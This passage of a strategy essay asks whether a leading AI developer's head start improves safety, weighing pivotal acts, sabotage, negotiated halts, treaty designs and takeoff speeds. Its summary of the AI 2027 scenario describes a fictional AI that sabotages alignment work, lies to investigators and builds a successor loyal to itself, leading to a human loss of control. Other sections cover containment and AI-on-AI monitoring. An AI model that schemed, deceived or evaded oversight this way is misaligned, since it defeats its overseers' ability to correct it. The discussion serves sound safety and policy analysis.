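| 99% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 90% |

Having many AIs is safer than having one when alignment is easy, unless a single misaligned AI can overpower the rest. If alignment is hard, having many helps only if a small aligned minority can protect people.

The independence assumption is doubtful. Developers use similar methods and data, so a flaw in the usual way of training AI could affect all ten systems. In the extreme case, either all ten are aligned or none are, and every figure in a row equals the figure for one AI. Critics of the argument think it unlikely that exactly one AI in ten would be aligned, because alignment would have to be just hard enough that nine developers fail and one of similar ability succeeds.

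Links between the systems can also help, because developers can learn from each other's mistakes. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* says that researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without having seen anything like it. After a few years of trial and error with earlier systems, developers had methods that worked reasonably well. But *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects that a fatal error leaves no chance to retrain the model and try again. A single leader can also learn from its own weaker systems, so this kind of learning doesn't require many developers.

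The philosophers who make the probability argument accept that a long war between AIs could kill people who had no part in it. If such wars were likely enough, relying on one AI might be safer. Their comparison also assumes that each AI is equally likely to be aligned whether there is one AI or many, but a careful leader with time to spare might raise that chance. If the leader raised it from 10% to 50%, one AI would be safer than ten AIs that each had a 10% chance, unless a single aligned AI among the ten was enough to protect people. If the chance is already 99%, as people who think alignment is easy expect, the leader could raise it by at most 1 percentage point.

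## The view that a lead should be used to halt development

If alignment needs many years of work, a leader can spend its whole lead on research and still fail. In the 100-month example, eight extra months raised the chance of success by about 1 percentage point. Someone who thinks alignment is that hard will say that extra time spent on research is wasted.

But a leader could use the same slack to stop or delay everyone, and so gain far more time than its own head start provides. Ten extra years would raise the chance of solving the 100-month problem to about 58%. Suppose a leader stakes its whole lead on winning a ten-year halt, and has nothing left if the attempt fails. For the 100-month problem, this beats eight months of research even if the attempt has only a 2% chance of working. For the 4-month problem, research alone already gives a 79% chance of success, so the attempt would need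 about a 77% chance of working. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the longer the odds they should accept on a halt. (The comparison assumes that nobody breaks the halt and that alignment research carries on at the same pace during it.)

A leader could try to bring about a halt in at least five ways. They differ in what they require of the leader's own AI, which matters because the leader has no time to solve alignment.

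| Route | What the leader's own AI must do | Must alignment come first? |
|---|---|---|
| A forceful act by the first capable project | Carry out one enormous task, such as disabling AI chips worldwide | Yes, at least for that task |
| Sabotage of rivals | Perhaps help with hacking | No, but an AI used for attacks has to stay within its orders |
| Laws that bind domestic rivals | Nothing | No |
| Stopping, and letting others overtake | Nothing, though evidence of its dangers may persuade people | No |
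| A verified deal between states | Nothing at first, but some versions later rely on AI for alignment research | No, but it must come before superintelligence |

### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued for a forceful act in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He guessed that two years after the leading developer can build AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to as well. He concluded that while only one or a few projects have such AI, one of them must perform a "pivotal act" large enough to stop everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he gives it to show the scale needed and doesn't recommend it as the actual plan.

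Yudkowsky also argues that no weak pivotal act exists, because an AI weak enough to be safe without alignment would be too weak to stop the rest of the world. On this view, the leader has to align a very powerful system, but only well enough to do one job. He says he would accept a system with slightly less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

This lower standard makes a pivotal act useful in a limited range of cases. Suppose it takes one year to align an AI for a single huge task and thirty years to align one that people could trust with any task. A leader with 18 months of slack could perform the act, then use the halt to finish the remaining alignment work. If the single task needs five years of alignment work, the same leader can't safely attempt it.

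Andrew Critch objected to the idea earlier in 2022, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. His main concern was that planning for years to shut down every other AGI project by force would damage the organisation doing it. Other institutions won't trust it or work with it, and as it grows, its staff will start to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If it obtains a powerful technology, it will be under pressure to act before its competitors can defend themselves, which could lead it to act rashly and make a catastrophe more likely.

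Critch wants humanity to be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for instance with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse weapons, but he doesn't think AGI developers should be the ones to plan and build that capability. In a follow-up essay the same year, he suggested that many people and institutions could together change the world's course through a series of smaller steps.

The obvious answer to Critch is that many institutions may not move fast enough. If Yudkowsky's guess is right, governments would have about two years to notice the danger, agree on a response and enforce it. A defender of pivotal acts can also say that mistrust and bad working relationships are worth accepting to prevent extinction. But that doesn't address the danger of rash action, which also adds to the risk of extinction. Critch's objections apply more strongly to a private company than to a state, which already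 has armed forces and laws to govern them. But rivals who learned of a state's plan might strike first.

There is a little evidence for Critch's prediction about mistrust. Replying to a critic, an AI Futures Project author complained that people online assume AI safety researchers plan to concentrate power to stop misaligned AI. The author conceded that the stereotype "has some basis in reality", because various past proposals were basically like that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, now proposes a treaty.

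### Sabotage and domestic law

A leading state could already use human agents and existing tools to hack rivals' data centres or corrupt their training runs. But each attack delays a rival only until it recovers. If an attack sets a rival back four months, a ten-year halt would take thirty successful attacks on that rival alone, and the rival would learn from each one.

States that are behind in AI can also use sabotage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects arguments about whether states could deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. It suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to carry out such attacks, because Russia can't otherwise compete in AI. A state that is far ahead has the most to lose from this kind of conflict.

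A government can stop all its own companies by law, so that each can use the country's lead over foreign developers to pause. Suppose two American companies are one month apart and both are six months ahead of any foreign developer. Neither can pause for long on its own without losing ground to the other. If the government stops both, they can pause for up to six months before a foreign developer catches up. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would take roughly that long to catch up during an American pause.

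Six months is too short for the 100-month problem, so the law would have to lead to something bigger, and Kokotajlo thinks it could. On Lawfare's podcast in August 2026, he said he might regret that almost nothing important happens in *AI 2040* until the United States and China make a deal. He now thinks a deal is more likely if the United States first adopts serious rules of its own. People who favour a tough line on China often argue that America can't restrain its companies until China agrees to do the same. Kokotajlo replies that Americans want regulation whatever China does. He was also encouraged by a petition from about 1,000 employees of AI companies, who wanted governments to be able to slow AI development and coordinate the slowdown internationally. He said OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it.

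Domestic politics could also go further than regulation and lead to a government takeover of the AI companies. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the scenario never considers this. The reader argued that if AI dominates an election, the candidate with the simplest solution will win, and a takeover is simpler than a treaty. A takeover would leave one American project in charge of the country's whole lead, and whoever ran it would decide whether to halt.

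### Stopping and being overtaken

A leading company could also stop development even if others continue, giving up its lead to convince people that the danger is real.

Halting development can persuade people when a warning doesn't, because a company that doesn't believe its own warning is unlikely to give up its lead. For example, officials might think there is a 20% chance that the next generation of AI is extremely dangerous. They might expect a company to issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger is real and 50% of the time if it isn't, since warnings also bring publicity. A warning should then raise their estimate from 20% to only 31%. If they think the company would abandon its lead 30% of the time when the danger is real but only 2% of the time when it isn't, seeing it stop should raise their estimate from 20% to 79%. The effect is weaker if officials suspect that the company stopped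 for another reason, such as a shortage of money or a technical failure it wants to hide.

The danger of stopping depends on who takes the lead next. Greenblatt's 2025 estimates of the risk of AI takeover give a rough idea: about 45% in roughly today's world, 75% if almost nobody makes an effort, and 7% under strong international cooperation. If a careful leader stops and the risk rises to 75% unless this brings about an international slowdown, stopping lowers the overall risk only if the chance of a slowdown is more than about 44%. (With his less hopeful 2026 estimate of a 19% risk under cooperation, the chance would have to be more than about 54%.) But if the next company is just as careful, a failed attempt leaves the risk at 45%, so even a small chance of success makes stopping worthwhile.

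So this route makes most sense for a leader whose rivals are about as careful as it is. It also allows only one attempt, because governments have only until the next company catches up to respond. After that, the former leader has no lead to offer in a negotiation, though it could keep some influence by sharing its safety research and the evidence that made it stop.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed plan for giving up a lead in exchange for a halt in development is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

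Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains that because neither side trusts the other, the deal has to be safe to sign even if the other side cheats as much as it can. The two governments first take joint control of new AI chips, which is fairly easy because only a few companies design or manufacture them. They then use sales records and the heavy electricity use of large data centres to find existing chips, and move them to sites that both countries can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would give a secret project about one chip for every 66 in the open.

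AI development continues, but under a limit on capability that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, they pause when AI reaches the level of top human geniuses. Developers use these systems to work on alignment without assuming that the systems are aligned. They keep the systems in guarded data centres, with so little bandwidth to the outside that copying a model out over the network would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor the systems and report anything suspicious to people.

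This wouldn't be enough to contain a superintelligence, so the halt comes before one is built. The halt can therefore begin before alignment is solved, but it requires AI that is good enough to make progress on alignment and weak enough to contain. In the scenario, people become confident around 2040 that the AIs are aligned, and give them control over the most dangerous decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. The move to superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Astral Codex Ten adds that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should wait.

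The deal leading up to that handover can't last for ever. Arms control treaties tend to break down. The START agreements between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project with 1.5% of the chips might also reach superintelligence, though by the plan's estimate this would take more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, training a dangerous AI might eventually take no more hardware than a university owns, which inspectors couldn't track. Astral Codex Ten therefore argues that the two countries in the deal should finish what they want to do within a decade or two.

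The AI Futures Project puts a secret project's chance of winning at less than 10%, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worth it. One reader replied that China would gain by signing the agreement and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow America down. This argument holds only if China would avoid getting caught, or would expect little punishment if it were caught.

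The punishment is called mutually assured compute destruction. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that America would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put nearly all of its in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's homeland. Each country's chips would also need regular messages from the other country to keep running. If America cheated, China could stop the messages and destroy the data centres. China would have to act quickly enough, which gets harder as the world builds more computing power.

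But China might not want to punish America for cheating, since America would then destroy China's data centres too. By that time, much of both economies would depend on data centres. Forethought points out that fear of retaliation would therefore discourage China from enforcing the agreement, whereas in nuclear deterrence it discourages a country from striking first. Cheating might also be hard to prove. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, observes that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether a training run breaks the rules. The plan has no fixed procedure for settling such disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that even an agreement where governments deal with each case as it comes would be significantly better than none.

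### MIRI's agreement

Scher and colleagues want to stop much earlier, before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. Their proposed agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could assemble more computing power outside monitored sites than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing AI.

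The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without monitoring. A single breakthrough could shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone provided roughly two years' worth of progress.

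The halt could last for decades. Before lifting it, governments might require years of successful alignment research and a broad consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement could fail sooner, for example if a member state ran a secret project, and that it would give up America's technological lead. But they think an American pause would gain only about six months for safety work, which is little to give up for a halt that might last decades.

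They disagree with Plan A about whether AI can safely help to solve alignment. They argue that the first AGIs may be too weak to solve it quickly, while stronger ones would be more likely to escape human control. Plan A depends on a level of capability in between, where AI can do the research and people can still contain it. If no such level exists, spending the 2030s building towards it brings the world closer to superintelligence without making it safer.

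The AI Futures Project's scenario includes a full shutdown, called Plan S, but doesn't recommend it. According to Zvi, the authors think a shutdown would be unstable and hard to win support for. Soares has doubts about Plan A, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to Plan S.

Supporters of a long halt also need to say what it is for. In a discussion of the scenario with the AI Futures Project, one reader suggested enhancing human intelligence so that smarter people could take up the problem. An author replied that raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations, or about 45 IQ points, would be almost impossible within 30 years. A contributor to the scenario preferred that governments restrict the supply of computing power and let algorithms improve slowly, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

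### Lead or near parity

Plan A expects China to accept a deal partly because China is behind in AI. An enforced deal that keeps the two countries level would appeal to the trailing country, but it also gives the leader a reason to refuse.

A simple bargaining model shows the problem. Suppose the race ends in disaster for both countries with probability *d*. If it doesn't, America wins with probability *p*. Winning is worth 1, while losing and disaster are both worth 0. Without a deal, America expects *p*(1 − *d*) and China expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). A deal avoids the disaster and divides a total value of 1 between them, so each will sign if its share is at least what it expects from racing.

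If *d* is 20% and the countries are level, America will accept any share above 40% and China will let it have up to 60%, so both would accept an even split. If America has a 90% chance of winning, it will demand at least 72% and China will let it have up to 92%. A deal is still possible, but America would accept an even split only if it thought the chance of disaster was above 44%.

In this model, if both countries agree about who is ahead, the range of deals they will both accept is exactly as wide as *d*, the chance of disaster. A lead then changes the terms of a deal but not whether one exists. If they disagree about who is ahead, there may be no deal at all. Suppose America thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, while China thinks the race is even. With *d* at 20%, America demands 72% and China demands 40%, for a total of 112%. They could agree only if both thought the chance of disaster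 was above about 29%.

That disagreement is plausible. The critique of the AI Futures Project's plan puts America's lead in AI at perhaps eight months. But China leads in industrial robots, batteries, electricity generation and many other technologies, so its leaders may not believe they are about to lose. One of the plan's authors agreed that this doubt would weaken China's reason to sign, but said that if China did catch up, America would have more reason to want a deal.

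Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, are the ones most likely to deter Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. In the model, Beijing should still accept such a deal if it is sure it would otherwise lose, but a real government might refuse out of pride or because it expected its position to improve.

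The balance of power would also shift after signing. Under Plan A, Chinese companies would gain access to published algorithms and China would nearly catch up in computing power. If the deal then collapsed into a race, Forethought warns, China would be much more likely to win than it is today. Carrying out the threat to destroy data centres would partly reverse this shift. Each country would keep a reserve of older chips out of reach, and by Forethought's figures China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth, though China would still have the algorithms. Forethought thinks the plan reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance, but would like a version that does more to keep the present balance.

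An American government that feared only Chinese dominance would reject the deal. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%.

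## The view that a fast takeoff makes even a short lead decisive

If a deal between states is unlikely, a leader may have to rely on its own head start. The value of that head start depends on how fast AI is advancing. Some people expect AI systems to speed up AI research so much that a developer with a lead of a few months would be years ahead in capability, perhaps far enough to dominate the world.

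### How a fixed lag becomes a large gap

Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, three months behind. An "ordinary month" here means the progress that human researchers make in a month without AI help. While both developers work at that pace, the leader is three ordinary months ahead.

Then the leader's AI systems become good enough to make progress ten times faster. After one month, the leader has made 10 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the rival has made 1, so the gap has grown from 3 months to 12. It reaches 21 after two months and 30 after three. At that point the rival's systems become good enough to speed up its own progress tenfold, and the gap stops growing.

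| | Both at normal speed | Both at ten times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar lag | 3 months | 3 months |
| Capability gap | 3 ordinary months | 30 ordinary months |
| Catch-up time if the leader stops | 3 months | 3 months |

At the higher speed, the rival has ten times as far to go but moves ten times as fast, so it still needs three months to catch up. A faster takeoff therefore widens the gap without letting the leader pause for longer.

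The pause gets longer only if the rival is slower than the leader was at the same stage, for instance because it has fewer chips. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) imagine this happening in August 2027 in their fictional scenario *AI 2027*. The leading Chinese company is two months behind the leading American one. AI multiplies the Chinese company's rate of algorithmic progress by 10 and the American company's by 25. If those rates held, the Chinese company would fall behind by another 15 months' worth of unaided algorithmic progress every month.

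In the scenario, though, only about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace, so making algorithmic progress 10 times faster makes overall progress only about 5 times faster. On this accounting, the tenfold overall speed in the table would require algorithms to improve 19 times faster than usual.

The gap can also close again once the leader runs out of improvements. The same paper gives the example of AI that makes research 100 times faster in a field where humans would have run out of improvements after five to ten years. The AI would run out after 18 to 37 days, and a rival three months behind would catch up three months later. Leaks can close the gap sooner.

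### The dangerous period gets shorter too

Suppose that, at the normal pace of progress, it takes five years to get from automated AI research to AI far beyond human experts. A three-month lead is then a twentieth of the takeoff. If progress is ten times faster, the takeoff lasts six months and the same lead is half of it, so the leader finishes when its rival is only halfway there. A fast takeoff therefore makes it much more likely that one developer will be the only one with such AI for a while.

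But researchers also have much less time to make the AI safe. Suppose human researchers would need a median of 24 months for the safety work, with the same spread of uncertainty as in the earlier examples, and could do it only during the takeoff or a pause.

| | Six-month takeoff | Five-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing with no lead | 8% | 82% |
| Chance of finishing with a three-month lead | 16% | 83% |
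| Gain from the lead | 8 points | 1 point |

The lead is worth far more in the fast takeoff, but the five-year takeoff is much safer even with no lead. A lead is valuable in a fast takeoff because there is so little time otherwise, and a slower takeoff would provide enough time to make the lead unnecessary. Someone who could choose between a three-month lead and a slower takeoff should therefore choose the slower takeoff.

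These numbers change if AI also speeds up safety research. With a tenfold speedup, researchers in the six-month takeoff would do 60 months of work without any lead and have an 82% chance of finishing. A three-month lead would add 30 months of work and raise the chance to 91%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether safety research speeds up as much as capabilities research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, gives a reason to doubt that it would in *IIIc. Superalignment*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Capabilities are easier to measure than alignment, so they may be easier for AI systems to improve.

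A short takeoff also leaves less time to learn from mistakes. If each round of noticing a failure, explaining it and testing a fix takes two months, a five-year takeoff allows 30 rounds and a six-month takeoff allows three. A three-month pause adds time for one more full round.

Aschenbrenner expects the kinds of failures to change during the takeoff. Developers now train models partly by having people rate their answers, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. If an AI writes a million lines of code in a language it invented, a rater can't tell whether the AI has hidden a security flaw in it. In a slow takeoff, developers would see this method start to fail while the consequences were small, but in a fast one, the first serious failure they notice could be a catastrophe. He also expects later systems to stop reasoning in English, which would remove one of the easiest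 ways to catch a model planning something harmful.

### Aschenbrenner's margin

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another essay in the series, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States and its allies need a "healthy lead" over China to get through this period. They could then "cash in" part of that lead, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of the takeoff or by moving much of their computing power to alignment research.

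He thinks the difference between a two-year lead and a two-month lead could decide the outcome. A leader two years ahead could take the six-month delay and still be 18 months in front, while one two months ahead would end up four months behind. He expects that the leader with the shorter lead wouldn't try to delay, because fear of China's own takeoff would make it proceed at full speed.

He also thinks that, in a fast enough takeoff, a lead of a few months could be enough for military dominance. These claims are more worrying together than separately, because a country two months ahead might be close enough to its rival to skip the safety work and still far enough ahead to win. Its dominance would then depend on an AI that nobody had properly checked.

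Most of his practical advice is about keeping the lead. In 2024 he thought that Western companies' better algorithms could soon be worth as much as 10 or even 100 times more computing power, but that China could easily steal them. Stealing a finished model would be worse, because a country that stole an automated AI researcher and took fewer precautions could get through the takeoff faster than the country that built it.

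Aschenbrenner dismisses a safety treaty with China as "fanciful", because either side could break it and race to superintelligence before the other could respond. He would rather have the United States use its lead to impose safety rules on everyone else, as it did with nuclear non-proliferation. *AI 2040* also addresses the risk of cheating, but tries to design an agreement that would withstand it.

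His argument relies on alignment being hard but solvable. He is optimistic that researchers can use descendants of today's methods to align slightly superhuman systems, then have those systems work out how to align their successors.

The argument also relies on China being in the race. Aschenbrenner expected China to make an all-out effort once its leaders understood what was at stake. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warns that an American push for a bigger lead could provoke it into doing so. If this is right, the push could eliminate the lead America already has.

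### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings that branch from a single decision. By autumn 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that speeds up algorithmic progress about 50-fold. DeepCent, its Chinese rival, is two months behind. An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Other tests suggest that Agent-4 thinks about deception and AI takeover more than its work requires. The evidence is inconclusive, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

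In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs but don't change Agent-4's aims. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than people. By November DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader, afraid of both American power and misaligned AI, offers major concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" The United States refuses the offer, and people eventually lose control to the AIs.

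In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. The researchers question the copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

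By December this has erased OpenBrain's lead. But the American government has made the five next-largest American AI companies close their AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain now has 50% of the world's AI computing power, up from 20%, and DeepCent has 10%. In January OpenBrain has a model that is both readable and aligned. By February its newest model makes research 200 times faster, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's, and American cyberattacks are slowing DeepCent down by 40%.

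Both endings start with the same two-month lead, so its size can't explain the difference. If two committee members changed their votes, one ending would become the other. In the race ending, the lead grows, and OpenBrain's leaders treat this as a reason to keep going. A longer lead makes it easier to stop, but it can also make winning look more certain and stopping more wasteful.

The slowdown also succeeds because alignment takes only about three months, with a lot of help from AI. If it had taken a year, OpenBrain would have lost its lead and still had no aligned model. OpenBrain then regains the lead by using its reserve of computing power, without which a leader could pause only once.

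OpenBrain is also lucky to get any warning. *AI 2027* calls it "very plausible" that nobody would catch an AI scheming like Agent-4. Even in the slowdown ending, some people ask for more time when superintelligence arrives in April 2028. OpenBrain doesn't agree because DeepCent is too close behind, so OpenBrain relies on safety tests written mostly by AIs.

The authors wrote the race ending first, because it seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending as a more hopeful path from the same point, but they say it isn't what they would recommend. A scenario like this can show how a lead might help or fail to help, but not how often each would happen.

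### How fast could a takeoff be?

The scenario has AI go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at everything over the course of 2027. The authors of *AI 2027* called this roughly their median guess but thought it could plausibly be five times faster or slower, which gives a range from about ten weeks to five years. A three-month lead would cover the whole of the ten-week takeoff but only a twentieth of the five-year one. (They have since clarified that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later.)

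Much of the disagreement is about diminishing returns. Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and does twice as much research per month each time its AI becomes twice as good at research. The next doubling is harder, because the company has already found the easiest improvements.

If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, each takes three-quarters as long as the last. With a first doubling of four months, the first five take about a year, and later ones are faster still. If each needs three times as much research, each takes one and a half times as long, and the first five take more than four years. A takeoff driven by better software alone therefore depends on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder.

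The need to run experiments could also slow a takeoff, because adding researchers doesn't add chips to run them on. In the scenario, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 each think about 50 times faster than a human, and each is better at AI research than any person. They still make algorithmic progress only about 50 times faster, because they spend so much of their time waiting for experiments. Someone who thinks experiments limit progress more than the scenario assumes should expect a slower takeoff from the same AI.

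Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI research may already be entering this feedback loop, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. But the share of work that AI does can be a misleading guide to how much faster research gets. If AI did half of a research project instantly and the other half took as long as before, the project would finish only twice as fast. For the project to finish ten times faster, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly. A company could have AI write almost all its code and still be far from a tenfold speed-up if people were slow to choose experiments or had to wait for results.

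More than half the experts in a 2023 survey gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. The question was about technology in general, and respondents had no precedent to learn from. In work for Forethought quoted by Rendall and colleagues, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without a collective slowdown. This would be ten times the usual pace, but spread over ten years, which is very different from most of the change happening in 2027.

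### Turning capability into dominance

A fast takeoff could put a leader far ahead in capability, but that lead is decisive only if it lets the leader dominate its rivals. Aschenbrenner suggests it would, comparing a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years in the Gulf War. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He thinks the leader could even defeat a nuclear power by finding its submarines with better sensors, sabotaging its weapons with millions of tiny drones, and building thousands of interceptors for every missile.

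Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace are much more doubtful. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, they argue that nuclear weapons will limit what an AI leader can demand as long as its rivals can strike back after an attack. To prevent that, the leader would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down almost every missile.

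Destroying all the weapons at once is extremely hard. Seawater blocks radar, engineers design submarines to be quiet, and a country that fears an attack can use decoys or play recordings of submarines underwater. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each, the attacker has only a 60% chance of destroying all ten. Even at 99% each, there is about a 10% chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. The attacker also can't rehearse against the real target, so its leaders would have to trust an AI's estimate of these odds.

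Winter-Levy adds that a country with an advantage may be unwilling or unable to use it. When the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it didn't attack the Soviet Union, and its superior technology didn't bring victory in Vietnam or against the Taliban.

A fast takeoff weakens some of these objections, because defenders need time to adapt. Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states can respond. A rival would notice the leader filling the ocean with sensors or building huge missile defences, but might not notice that AI had made the leader much better at analysing its existing satellite images. Armed forces would still need to test new systems and change their procedures, which usually takes much longer than inventing the technology.

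Industry takes time as well. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, but American and Chinese factories don't reach a million new robots a month until the end of 2028. In 2029 both countries have formidable new weapons, and they make a deal. The American lead, which was three months in late 2027, never turns into a military victory over China. This outcome is an authorial choice, but the timing illustrates the problem. If a leader needs a year after reaching superintelligence to build the weapons that would give it dominance, a rival three months behind will have superintelligence nine months before those weapons are ready.

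A short lead is more likely to be decisive if the leader can win with software alone. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider cyberattacks on command networks perhaps the most plausible way to stop a nuclear response. Aschenbrenner mentions hacking that could shut down a rival's armed forces before the leader has deployed its AI widely. Whether a few months are enough therefore depends heavily on how well military networks can resist an AI far better at hacking than any person, and nobody can test that in advance.

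The basic safety argument requires only that a leader that wants to pause stay in front, not that it be dominant. But whether it can pause safely also depends on what rivals believe about dominance. As Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two countries can both expect to win a war. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a country quicker to attack in a crisis. If governments instead believed that superintelligence would take years to overcome nuclear weapons and build up an industrial advantage, coming second would look less disastrous. Both sides would have less reason to rush, and the leader could use more of its lead to work on safety.

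## The view that a gradual takeoff erodes any lead

A few months' lead is most likely to be decisive if rivals have nothing comparable when the leader's AI takes off. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that they will have something nearly as good:

1. It is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anybody builds AGI.
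2. The slightly worse version would already bring almost as much economic growth and military power.
3. Many developers will therefore build such systems and put them to use.
4. When one of them builds the first AGI, the others will be close behind.

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, several times faster than today, so even his slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards.

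Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on this debate, interprets the argument that a gradual takeoff erodes any lead to mean that the runners-up can defend themselves fairly well with their own AI and will soon reach the leader's current level, even if the leader has moved further ahead by then. That would make it hard for the leader to dominate anyone and would limit how long the leader could pause.

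Yudkowsky rejects the second step, arguing that a system with 95% of the necessary technology might have far less than 95% of the effect, or even less than 10%. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but they haven't made even a tenth of our progress in space travel. Christiano replies that evolution didn't optimize chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies try to make every generation of AI as useful as they can. Yudkowsky thinks the comparison still shows that a small change in design can produce a huge jump in ability, whatever the design was optimized for.

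Both views could be partly right. Issawiki describes a takeoff that is gradual until AI gets close to human-level general intelligence and fast afterwards. This could be bad for safety because rivals would have years to catch up during the gradual part, so the leader might enter the fast part only a few weeks ahead. The leader would then have almost no time to pause, even though those few weeks might decide who wins.

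### How rivals catch up

A rival can gain on the leader in at least six ways, and a pause affects each of them differently.

| Channel | What the rival gains | If the leader pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Methods that work, and knowledge of which ones to try | The leader has fewer new results to publish, but rivals can still apply the old ones |
| Staff moves | Practical knowledge that nobody wrote down | Moves may increase if researchers want to keep building |
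| Theft | Code, or a complete model | A thief can take the whole lead at once |
| Copying outputs | A model trained on the answers of the leader's model | Copying continues while the leader sells access |
| The rival's own research | New discoveries | It continues at full speed |
| Investment | Money and chips, because the leader's profits attract investors to the whole industry | It continues if investors expect the rival to overtake |

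The leader could keep its methods secret and its best models private, which would slow publication and copying and hide some of the profits that attract investors to rivals. But a company that doesn't sell its best work earns less, and may fall behind competitors that sell theirs and spend the money on more research. Secrecy therefore works best for a developer with another source of money, such as a patient parent company or a government.

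Stolen secrets don't always help immediately. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. A thief who steals a finished AI model, however, can run it straight away with enough chips.

### Kokotajlo's reply

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to dominate the world.

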